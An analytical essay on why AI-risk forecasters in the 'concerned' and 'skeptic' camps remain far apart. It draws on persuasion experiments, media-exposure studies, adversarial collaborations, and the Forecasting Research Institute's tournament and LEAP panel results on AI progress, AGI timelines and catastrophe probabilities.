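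People often leave their values unstated, so a study of what they say could easily miss them. Still, the method seems able to find value conflicts, since a third of the disagreements in the podcast's debate about AI companions were evaluative. Two doctoral students accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation, but they checked only the extraction of arguments, not the sorting of disagreements into types. A podcast guest may also give reasons that sound good in public but had little to do with how they formed the opinion, and Koçak and colleagues make no claim about private reasoning.

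They cite the 2023 study as independent support for their conclusion that the dispute isn't mainly moral. The support is weak, because none of the four hypotheses that Rosenberg and colleagues examined was about moral values. Still, the two studies are quite consistent, since the skeptics regarded even a 1 percent risk of extinction as high, which would be surprising if they cared less about extinction.

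### Whether "worldview" explains the gap

Rosenberg and colleagues call the deeper differences "fundamental worldview disagreements" and say they don't know where these come from. The phrase may name the differences without explaining them. Saying that Colin forecasts a low risk because he has a skeptical worldview explains nothing if our only evidence for that worldview is his low forecast.

A difference in worldview could explain the disagreement about AI if it also predicted what people think about other subjects. The researchers want to know whether the camps would differ in the same way in debates unrelated to AI. One could test this by giving both groups a dozen old forecasting questions, with names and dates disguised, on which precedent suggested one answer and a plausible theory suggested another. If the concerned participants sided with the theory more often, they would have a general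 habit of mind that might explain their view of AI. The answers would also show which group's habit had been more accurate. If the groups answered alike, calling their disagreement a difference in worldview would only restate that they disagree about AI.

If the habit is real, past experience could easily have produced it. Imagine that Colin has spent ten years forecasting elections and wars, on questions that closed within months. People often had clever theories about why everything was about to change, and they were usually wrong. Ruth spent the same ten years in machine learning, where people who extended a line on a graph kept making better forecasts than people who said progress would be slow. Each learned which kind of argument to trust, and each lesson was right for the field it came from.

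This would be selective exposure to evidence about methods rather than to arguments about AI, and eight weeks of essays and video calls would do little to reduce it.

People's worldviews could also influence which field they choose. Forecasting tournaments may attract people who already distrust grand theories, and AI safety may attract people who enjoy long arguments. To separate the two effects, researchers could test newcomers to both fields on their first day and again a few years later. If the two groups already differ on the first day and don't grow further apart, their work didn't give them their worldviews.

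## Studies in which hearing the other side did change beliefs

The failures of 2022 and 2023 would be weak evidence about why the AI camps disagree if hearing the other side never changed anyone's mind. The more often exposure works, the stronger that evidence is. Suppose two months of common exposure would have an 80 percent chance of bringing the camps much closer if selective exposure were keeping them apart, and a 5 percent chance if something else were. Seeing them stay apart would then have a likelihood ratio of 0.20/0.95, or about 0.21, which cuts the odds that selective exposure is the cause almost fivefold. If the first chance were 10 percent instead of 80, the ratio would be 0.90/0.95, or about 0.95, and we would learn almost nothing.

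Experiments on AI risk, politics and scientific disputes suggest that exposure does work, but mainly for certain people and certain kinds of belief.

### An evening at Harvard

On March 11, 2026, Nate Soares gave a public talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the five alignment researchers whose opinions mattered so much to the concerned group in 2023. He spoke for about 13 minutes, then took questions for 35 minutes from Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, and for another 13 from the audience. Kestin had collected counterarguments beforehand. One was that language models learn from human writing, so they may be better able than earlier kinds of AI to understand what people want.

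Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, report the audience's answers before and after the event. The main question was how likely AI was to cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, if companies kept developing it largely unimpeded. Of about 180 people in the room, 89 answered both times. Their median estimate rose from 50 to 70 percent, and the share who agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority rose from 93 to 96 percent.

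The change in the median makes the overall shift look larger than it was. People chose from seven ranges, and the researchers counted each answer as the midpoint of its range, so the median could only jump from one midpoint to another. The mean rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Most people (54 of the 89) gave the same answer twice, while 29 moved up and six moved down.

Those who moved were mostly people who had heard less about the subject:

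| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Before the talk, people's familiarity with the arguments had no clear relation to their estimates. Afterwards, those who had been less familiar with the arguments gave higher estimates than those who had been more familiar. Hearing the same talk left newcomers and self-described experts further apart than before. If these groups had been the opposing camps, the talk would have counted as a failure to bring them closer through common exposure, even though it changed many people's minds.

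The fall among the ten experts comes from two people. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to appreciate counterarguments like the one about language models, but they call the result tentative. The two could easily have hesitated between neighboring ranges and picked the lower one the second time.

The overall rise is too large to be chance. Kestin and Soares calculate that the data are 3,734 times as likely under the best-fitting hypothesis as under the hypothesis that people were equally likely to move up or down. Picking the best-fitting hypothesis after seeing the data exaggerates the ratio, but not by enough to matter. However, the ratio can't show why people moved, and no control group answered twice without hearing the talk. The audience had chosen to come to an event with an alarming title, and some may have felt they ought to look convinced, though the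 survey was anonymous. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If none of them changed their minds, the share who moved up falls from 33 to 22 percent.

The pattern by familiarity also has a problem, because the researchers asked about familiarity only after the event. The more the talk surprised people, the less they may have thought they had known beforehand. That would make newcomers look easier to persuade even if they weren't.

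Few participants can have been like the 2023 skeptics, since the median estimate was already 50 percent. The survey could also easily have missed a change in such people's views, because its lowest range was "under 5%". The median skeptic could have gone from 0.1 to 4 percent, a fortyfold increase, and ticked the same box.

### Four essays and a placebo

An experiment ten years earlier had the comparison group and follow-up that the Harvard study lacked. In *AI Persuasion Experiment* (2016), a post on his earlier blog, Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander explained that he had been trying to write a persuasive essay about AI risk and wanted to know whether other people's were better. He assigned readers one of five essays based on the last digit of their birth date. Four argued that AI was dangerous, and the fifth, a placebo, was about whether we live in a simulation.

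About three thousand people took part in the experiment, according to Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results*. Scott Alexander removed the authors' names, and 67 percent of readers had no idea who had written their essay, so most could not discount it because of its source. Seventy percent of readers said they finished their essay.

He had decided in advance to judge the essays by one question, "Overall, how concerned are you about AI risk?", answered on a scale from 1 to 10. Readers' concern rose by an average of half a point. The four AI essays together raised concern significantly more than the placebo did, but he found no significant differences among the four. On more specific questions, the largest increases were in readers' belief that a superintelligent AI would turn hostile and that human-level AI could become superintelligent within a year (up 0.4 each). Their belief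 that human-level AI would become superintelligent within 30 years, which they already thought fairly likely, did not change.

People with only "a little familiarity" with the subject became 0.8 points more concerned. Given the smaller sample, Alexander thought this was too close to the average of 0.5 to mean much, though it is in the same direction as the Harvard result.

A month later, about two thirds of the effect remained, and all four groups were still significantly more concerned than the placebo group. A commenter noted that 3,627 people had taken the first survey and only 2,347 the second, so those who stayed may have been the ones who liked the subject. Another thought readers were being polite, since they could tell whether their essay was meant to persuade them. Alexander replied that half the readers had not answered any questions before reading, so they had no earlier number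 to raise. The second commenter pointed out that people can also become more willing to agree with a claim just because someone is trying to convince them of it.

A half-point change in concern is not the same as a change in estimated probability. One reader found four people in the data who gave 10 out of 10 to human-level AI arriving by 2100, to it turning hostile and to it defeating humanity, but rated their own concern at 1 or 2. They may have thought that somebody else was dealing with the problem, or that nobody could solve it.

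The comments also show that an essay can answer the wrong objection. One reader stopped at the point where her essay misdescribed what she was thinking. The video calls of 2023 should have avoided this, because participants could state their objections and hear answers to them. The skeptics still changed their views very little, so this problem can't be the main obstacle to persuading them.

### Paying people to watch the other channel

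Many of the Harvard audience and Alexander's readers had no firm position on the subject before they encountered the case. Political partisans are more like the AI camps because they have already picked a side and often distrust the other side's sources.

In 2020, the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla paid regular viewers of Fox News, a conservative American channel, to watch its rival CNN. They told Picot, in *Priority Theme Spotlight*, that they found suitable households using data from internet-connected televisions. They then asked which viewers would be willing to switch and chose at random among those who were. Lempinen (2022), in *When Fox News viewers flip to CNN, their opinions shift too*, gives the sample as 763 people, about 40 percent of whom received $15 an hour to watch CNN for four weeks. These viewers had been watching about 14 hours of Fox a week. During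 the study they watched an average of 5.8 hours of CNN a week, or roughly 23 hours in all. To get paid, they had to pass quizzes on the programs, and on average they got 12.4 of 15 questions right.

Compared with the unpaid group, the paid group became 6 points more likely to believe that other countries had controlled the pandemic better than the United States, and 7 points more likely to support voting by mail, according to the Yale Alumni Magazine. They were 6 points less likely to think that Joe Biden would end police funding. Their warmth towards Donald Trump fell by 3 points, but the researchers found no effect on how they voted.

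These viewers learned from CNN even though they disliked it and their opinion of it did not improve. Broockman and Kalla had thought they might reject everything the channel told them. The researchers suggest that the viewers learned because each channel leaves out facts that embarrass its own side. Fox, for example, had reported almost nothing about how much higher infection rates were in the United States than elsewhere. This is a simple case of selective exposure, and giving people the missing facts changed what they believed. Lempinen reports that attitudes to policing and climate change stayed largely the same. Viewers had presumably heard both sides of those arguments many times.

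Most of the viewers soon went back to Fox. Lempinen reports that two months after the payments ended, their opinions had returned almost completely to where they started. Kalla was more cautious in the Yale Alumni Magazine, which reports that the later data were inconclusive but many of the effects seemed to have faded.

Other experiments changed what people saw on social media. Levy (2020), in *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization*, offered Facebook users subscriptions to up to four liberal or four conservative news outlets. Of the 37,494 people who completed the first survey, 17,635 answered another about two months later. About half of those offered outlets accepted at least one, and they visited the outlets' websites. Compared with people offered news from their own side, those offered news from the other side became slightly less hostile to the opposing party. Among those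 who subscribed, the gap in warmth between the two parties shrank by about one degree on a 100-degree scale. That gap had grown by 4 to 11 degrees over the previous two decades, depending on the measure. Levy found no effect on political opinions.

In *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*, Bail, Argyle and colleagues (2018) surveyed Democrats and Republicans who used Twitter at least three times a week, then paid a randomly chosen group to spend a month following an account that reposted messages from the other side. Republicans who followed the liberal account became more conservative. Democrats who followed the conservative account became slightly more liberal, but the change was too small to rule out chance.

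Levy and Bail may have reached different results because they used different material. *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* points out that the Facebook participants saw posts from news outlets, whereas the Twitter account also passed on messages from politicians and other opinion leaders. News stories sometimes give readers facts they didn't know, but a politician's message may mostly remind them why they dislike that politician.

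Showing people less material from their own side does not seem to change their views much either. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* describes an experiment on 23,377 users during the 2020 US election. Reducing what these users saw from like-minded sources by about a third had no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes, including how extreme their politics were and whether they believed false claims.

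### Scientists who worked with their opponents

The 2023 study borrowed its method from science, where adversarial collaborations have a longer record. Isch, Tetlock and Clark asked their 29 scholars whether anyone had changed their beliefs by the end. About 34 percent described some change, 24 percent described none, and 41 percent gave more complicated answers. These figures probably overstate how often beliefs change, because they leave out abandoned projects. One scholar said that people don't change their minds much but "just open them a little wider." Another, whose side had won, thought the losers probably should have changed their views but "were slow to come around." A third had discovered that one of their own team's analytical choices had partly caused the conflict between the two sides' results.

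By this standard, the AI forecasters don't look especially stubborn. Half of the participants in 2023 moved at least slightly towards the other camp. Few moved far, but large shifts were also rare among the scholars.

The scholars mostly valued their projects for other reasons. They thought the work was harder than usual but better, because they had to justify choices that a friendly colleague would have let pass. One example is a collaboration on whether conservatives are less willing than liberals to change their beliefs, which psychologists have argued about for decades. Bowes, Clark and colleagues (2025), in *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right, symmetry thesis, or rigidity-of-extremes*, brought together researchers who had published on different sides. They listed 44 ways of measuring rigidity and found only one that everybody accepted, which was how far people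 change their beliefs when shown evidence. They then tested 6,181 Americans and found that conservatives were more rigid, but only by a tiny amount.

The researchers agreed on the size and direction of this effect. They still expected both those who thought conservatives more rigid and those who thought the two sides alike to read it as support for their own view. They had deliberately not fixed in advance how large an effect would count. Bowes and colleagues write that researchers "(including us) may need to update our beliefs", a fairly mild concession after two large studies.

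In the same data, people with more extreme politics changed their beliefs less when they saw evidence, but the difference was only 1 to 1.5 points on a scale from −100 to 100 for each standard deviation of extremity. Extreme views don't seem to make ordinary people much harder to persuade, at least on political questions, so the extremity of the AI camps' forecasts does little to explain why the camps persisted in them.

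In at least one recent dispute, the two camps' confidence in the main hypotheses converged after they saw the results of new experiments. The researchers had disagreed about whether people overestimate the number of minority faces in a picture even more when that group is also a minority where they live. In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (2026), Mellers, Yuan and colleagues used language models to set out the competing claims and suggest experiments, which the researchers then refined and ran. People did overestimate more when the group was also a local minority.

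McQueen and Müller, the theorists who doubted that opponents concede much without an experiment, propose a lower bar for disputes that lack one. A collaboration can succeed without either side abandoning its position, as long as the critic admits that a new argument answers an objection or the defender admits that the theory needs revising. Before objecting, the critic has to build the strongest version of the theory and practice defending it, while the real defender checks the work. When McQueen and Müller tried this on a theory linking consciousness to quantum physics, they found that the theory needed far more complicated equations than expected.

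The participants in the AI risk debate summarized each other's views, but the researchers did not ask them to defend the other side's views against new objections. If a skeptic had spent a week arguing for a 20 percent risk while a concerned participant corrected the mistakes, the skeptic might have learned which objections already had good answers. The skeptic might also have returned to 0.1 percent with better reasons for it.

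### How the AI exercises compare

Longer exposure did not generally produce more change:

| | What people knew beforehand | Time spent | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard audience | From a little to expert level | 1 hour | Mean estimate up 6 points the same evening |
| Essay readers, 2016 | Mostly familiar with the debate | One essay | Up 0.5 on a 10-point scale, then 0.3 after a month |
| Fox viewers, 2020 | Little of what CNN covered | 23 hours | 6 or 7 points on some questions, mostly gone after two months |
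| Concerned group, 2023 | A great deal | 31 hours | Median down 5 points |
| Skeptics, 2023 | Months of earlier debate | 80 hours | Median up 0.02 points |

These changes are on different scales, so only the rough pattern matters. People may learn most of what will surprise them about AI risk in the first hour they spend on it, in which case the 70th hour would add little for anyone.

The 2022 tournament is harder to explain this way, because the superforecasters' median for AI extinction fell even though many of them were supposedly new to the arguments. The order in which they heard the two sides may have mattered. The superforecasters spent their first weeks of discussion with each other, while the Harvard newcomers heard Soares first, and both groups moved towards the side they heard early on.

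What people return to after hearing the other side may matter more than how long they heard it. One essay about AI still had most of its effect after a month, while 23 hours of CNN had lost most of its effect after two months. The Fox viewers went back to a channel that contradicted what they had learned, whereas hardly anyone in 2016 had a nightly program telling them not to worry about AI. The participants in 2023 stayed in their usual surroundings throughout. A concerned participant who worked in AI safety spent about four hours a week on the study and presumably many more among worried colleagues, so even the Fox viewers got a larger share of their information from the other side.

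Trust seems to matter less when people can check a claim. A Fox viewer who dislikes CNN can still look up infection rates. Colin can't look up what an AI would want in 2060, so he has to decide how much to trust Ruth's reasoning.

The scientists also had experimental results, which the forecasters lacked. The two camps in the dispute about minority faces converged when they saw data from experiments they had designed together. But opponents can agree on the data and still interpret it differently, as the psychologists studying rigidity show. The AI camps did agree on some questions worth watching, but most of the answers were years away, so they had to reach their conclusions without them.

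## Whether watching the same AI progress has narrowed the gap

The forecasters had few new AI results to go on when they argued in 2022 and 2023, but they have had plenty since. Both camps have now seen the same results, as they once heard the same arguments. In one respect results are better than debate, because a skeptic who distrusts AI safety researchers doesn't have to take their word for a test score. If the camps disagree because they have seen different evidence, watching the same few years of AI progress should have brought them closer, at least on questions it bears on.

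### The first 38 answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved, and in September of that year the Forecasting Research Institute published the scores. AI had advanced faster than either group expected, and the superforecasters had underestimated it more. These are the average probabilities each group gave to what happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
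|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 2.5 |

The last column works like a likelihood ratio. Someone who started with even odds on which group understood AI progress better should favor the experts by 3.7 to 1 after the Olympiad result. Multiplying the ratios for all four outcomes gives about 65, but that would be right only if the four surprises were independent. All four happened largely because language models improved faster than almost anyone had predicted, so the evidence for the experts is probably much weaker than 65 to 1.

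Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, and the experts overestimated it more. The experts' median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, and the superforecasters' was $4.50. The actual price was $7.50. The experts expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The machines removed 0.01 million. So the experts may simply have expected new technology in general to advance quickly, which turned out to be right for AI.

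Across all 38 questions, the two sides were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference chance could easily produce. Both did far better than a sample of the educated public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

However, individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, which were to predict no change and to extend the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, enough to slightly beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule.

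*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an earlier test, in which the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of AI benchmarks from 2021 to 2023. Machine-learning researchers and superforecasters both underestimated progress at first. By the second year the researchers' forecasts were better calibrated, while the superforecasters' were still too low. These weren't the tournament's participants, but the result makes it risky to assume that seeing the same outcomes will be enough to bring two groups together.

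### Why nobody can settle it by comparing scores

The obvious way to decide which camp should defer to the other is to check whose forecasts have been more accurate so far. If the most accurate quarter of participants had put the risk of human extinction from AI at 5 percent and the least accurate quarter at 0.1 percent, skeptics would have a reason to raise their estimates without accepting anyone's argument. The reverse result would give the concerned camp a reason to lower theirs.

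The institute found that the correlations between forecasters' short-range accuracy and their estimates of the various long-range risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. A person who wants to defer to the most accurate forecasters will find that their risk estimates range from low to high.

This doesn't prove that good judgment about the near future is useless for 2100. Thirty-eight questions measure skill rather roughly, and a rough measure hides correlations. The standard correction is

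observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

where reliability is the share of the variation in a score that reflects something lasting instead of luck. Suppose that accuracy on these questions has a reliability of 0.3 and risk estimates have a reliability of 0.8. A true correlation of 0.4, which would be well worth knowing about, would then appear as about 0.2. Among 111 people, the number who finished the tournament, a correlation has to reach about 0.19 to count as significant, so a study of this size would miss it nearly half the time.

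Counting only the AI questions might also give a different result, since the experts did better on those and worried more about AI. But four outcomes with a common cause are weak evidence for ranking forecasters. Correctly predicting when an AI will win a mathematics medal also doesn't show that a forecaster is right about what such a capable AI would do.

Trend extrapolation has the best record of anything the institute tested, but it doesn't help here either, because the camps already disagreed about which trend to extend. Extending the trend in benchmark scores suggests that AI will soon pass human ability, while extending the trend in human survival suggests that humanity won't go extinct.

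More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, when the institute hopes to learn whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views about extinction. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who is known for his work on superintelligence, will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and the experts 9 percent. A "yes" would favor the experts by nine to one. A "no" would favor the superforecasters by only 0.99 to 0.91, so we would learn very little from the likelier answer.

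Some people conclude that nobody should defer to these numbers. AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay published in 2024 and reposted in October 2026, argues that such estimates, unlike almost every other forecast policymakers see, come from no validated model or method. One of its two writers advises the institute on its current panel and thinks that work extremely valuable, so he objects to forecasts of AI extinction in particular. The accuracy results support him on validation. The tournament seriously tried to connect long-range estimates to a track record, but no connection has appeared so far, so neither the skeptics' 0.12 percent nor the concerned group's 20 percent has been validated.

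### A panel that answers every month

The Forecasting Research Institute now tracks opinion about AI through the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which it launched publicly in November 2025 after running the first surveys that summer. *Introducing LEAP* describes a three-year project whose experts include computer scientists, economists, people from AI companies and policy researchers. The institute also surveys 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Its white paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), says the monthly surveys ask what people believe about AI's capabilities, adoption and effects, and why.

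Panelists give written reasons with their forecasts. After each wave, the institute publishes the results with an analysis of those reasons, so members can find out what the others thought, but LEAP is a survey and doesn't put them in teams or video calls where they must answer one another. This makes it a rough counterpart to the earlier exercises, since participants in 2023 had the debate as well as two months of news, while LEAP's members mostly have the news.

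The superforecasters again started out by underestimating AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts by several groups, including ones that he and other members had made for the panel. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, and that experts had done so by less. He had expected AI to score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and most panelists had expected less. AI reached 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. The superforecasters expected the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it passed $100 billion in July. Todd had argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility, so he may be readier than most to notice forecasts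 that were too low, though he includes his own among them.

He also notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. The 2023 skeptics had doubted that capable AI would quickly transform the world, and someone with that view could see AI surpass the benchmarks without much change in the economy and still feel fairly comfortable.

In spring 2026 the institute repeated a question from its first survey. Panelists had to place AI's effect on society by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, devised by the writer Nate Silver, where credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the average expected level among people who answered both times:

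| | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Gap | 0.36 | 0.17 | −0.19 |

More than half of the gap between superforecasters and experts disappeared in nine months, although no one organized a debate between them. By 2026 the superforecasters' forecasts almost exactly matched the experts' forecasts from the year before. The comparison uses the same people at both times, so dropouts can't explain the change.

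This is the clearest convergence between superforecasters and experts in any of the institute's studies of AI, and the news was directly relevant to the question. Individual changes varied a good deal around the averages, with about a quarter of participants moving by more than a full level, 15 percent up and 11 percent down. Some superforecasters may also have moved because they had read the experts' published answers, not only because of the news.

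### When AGI might arrive

The same survey covered AGI, defined as a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the human labor.

| | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that most panelists will agree AGI exists before 2100 | 80% | 80% |
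| Median year, if that happens | 2050 | 2047 |
| Year by which AI will probably complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time | 2030 | 2028 |

The superforecasters' dates are now slightly earlier than the experts'. The years in the middle row assume that AGI arrives this century. On that assumption, experts gave a 75 percent chance of arrival by 2065. If we include the 20 percent chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century, the median expert's estimate reaches 50 percent in about the late 2050s.

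The question also asks what panelists will agree on, which isn't quite the same as what will exist. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the blogger titotal pointed out a related problem in one of the institute's early reports. The report presented some answers as the probability of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, but the survey had asked what percentage of panelists would choose "rapid" in 2030. Someone certain that progress would be slow should still have answered 30 percent if they expected 30 percent of panelists to choose "rapid". The institute corrected its report. The AGI question does ask for a probability, but someone who expects AGI in 2045, followed by five years of dispute over whether it counts, should still answer 2050.

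Forecasters can also reach similar numbers through different reasoning. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the two groups forecast similar progress on most questions, but the written reasons showed deep disagreement. Some forecasters thought the boom in data centers was a bubble. Others expected AI agents to raise companies' revenues sharply without adding staff.

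### Agreement on dates and disagreement on danger

The camps of 2023 agreed that powerful AI would probably exist by 2100 but were still far apart on the danger, so the closeness of 2050 and 2047 doesn't show that the gap over AI risk has closed. Similar forecasts on the Richter scale wouldn't show this either, since AI could reach level 10 by curing every disease or by killing everyone. The superforecasters had come to expect a bigger effect from AI, but they were still more optimistic about it than the experts. In the spring 2026 survey, 70 percent of the superforecasters expected AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive, compared with 58 percent of the experts.

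A LEAP survey from May to June 2026 included questions about catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers two events of very different sizes. The smaller is an AI-driven event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median superforecaster gave this a 70 percent chance and the median expert 62 percent, so superforecasters were more worried than experts about events of this size.

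The larger event is a catastrophe in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years. The 2022 tournament used nearly the same definition, so the forecasts can be compared. The panel's overall medians come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), and the 2022 medians come from Hadshar.

| AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
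|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| LEAP experts, if AI progress is slow to 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| LEAP experts, if it is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The LEAP experts' 5 percent for 2100 lies between the forecasts of the two groups in 2022, but this doesn't show that the groups converged, because LEAP surveyed different experts. Many of the tournament's experts had some connection with effective altruism, whereas LEAP draws on a wider range of people, so its experts could easily have given 5 percent in 2022 as well. The institute's account of the survey reports the experts' medians for this question but not the superforecasters', so it can't show how far apart the two groups are now.

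The institute also does not appear to have asked the original participants the original questions again. The tournament asked about extinction by 2100, and the 2023 study asked about existential catastrophe by 2100. LEAP's question covers neither, since a disaster that killed a tenth of humanity would leave more than seven billion people alive. In 2023 the median skeptic thought mass death from AI was about ten times as likely as an existential catastrophe, so the two camps could agree completely on LEAP's question and still disagree widely about extinction.

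Comparisons with other surveys are even less reliable. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk to have at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. LEAP's experts gave the catastrophe they were asked about a 0.3 percent chance of happening by 2030. The two panels seem much more likely to have meant different things by "catastrophic" than to disagree this much.

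The Forecasting Research Institute has also started asking AI models for forecasts. In September 2026, the median forecast of four leading models was 6 percent for an AI catastrophe by 2050 and 12.3 percent by 2100, roughly three times and two and a half times the LEAP experts' figures. The institute notes that one AI model had matched superforecasters on the institute's forecasting benchmark that July. Using that result as a reason to trust the models about 2100 has the same weakness as relying on a human forecaster's record.

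### How much AI progress could change a forecast

The last two rows of the table let us estimate how much news about AI progress would change the experts' forecasts. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. Moving from the slow scenario to the rapid one raises the experts' median for 2100 from 2 to 10 percent, which multiplies the odds by 5.4 (an increase of 1.7 in log-odds).

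Suppose a 2023 skeptic at 0.12 percent had firmly expected the slow world, found himself in the rapid one, and gave the news that weight. His forecast would rise to about 0.65 percent, less than a third of the distance in log-odds to the concerned group's 20 percent, even after the most dramatic AI progress the survey describes. If a concerned participant were equally surprised and gave the news the same weight, her forecast would rise too, and the gap in log-odds wouldn't change.

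This uses the LEAP experts' weights, and a skeptic might use different ones. But it fits the 2023 participants' expectation that their forecasts would hardly change if AI solved a famous open problem in mathematics. Todd writes that an AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, though mathematicians have not yet formally validated the result.

News about how people respond to AI may matter more, and forecasters disagree about what it means. When Anthropic held back a powerful model called Mythos, some LEAP members took this as a sign that dangerous capabilities had arrived and that governments would soon restrict a release. Others argued that companies' restraint takes the place of government action, and expected restrictions later. Optimists and pessimists about catastrophe agreed that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether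 smaller disasters would provoke protective measures before anything killed a tenth of humanity, much the same argument James and Riley had in 2023.

The best evidence would come from asking the 22 participants from 2023 their original question again. They also recorded how much particular events would change their forecasts, so the researchers could check whether any of those events that have happened changed the forecasts by that much.
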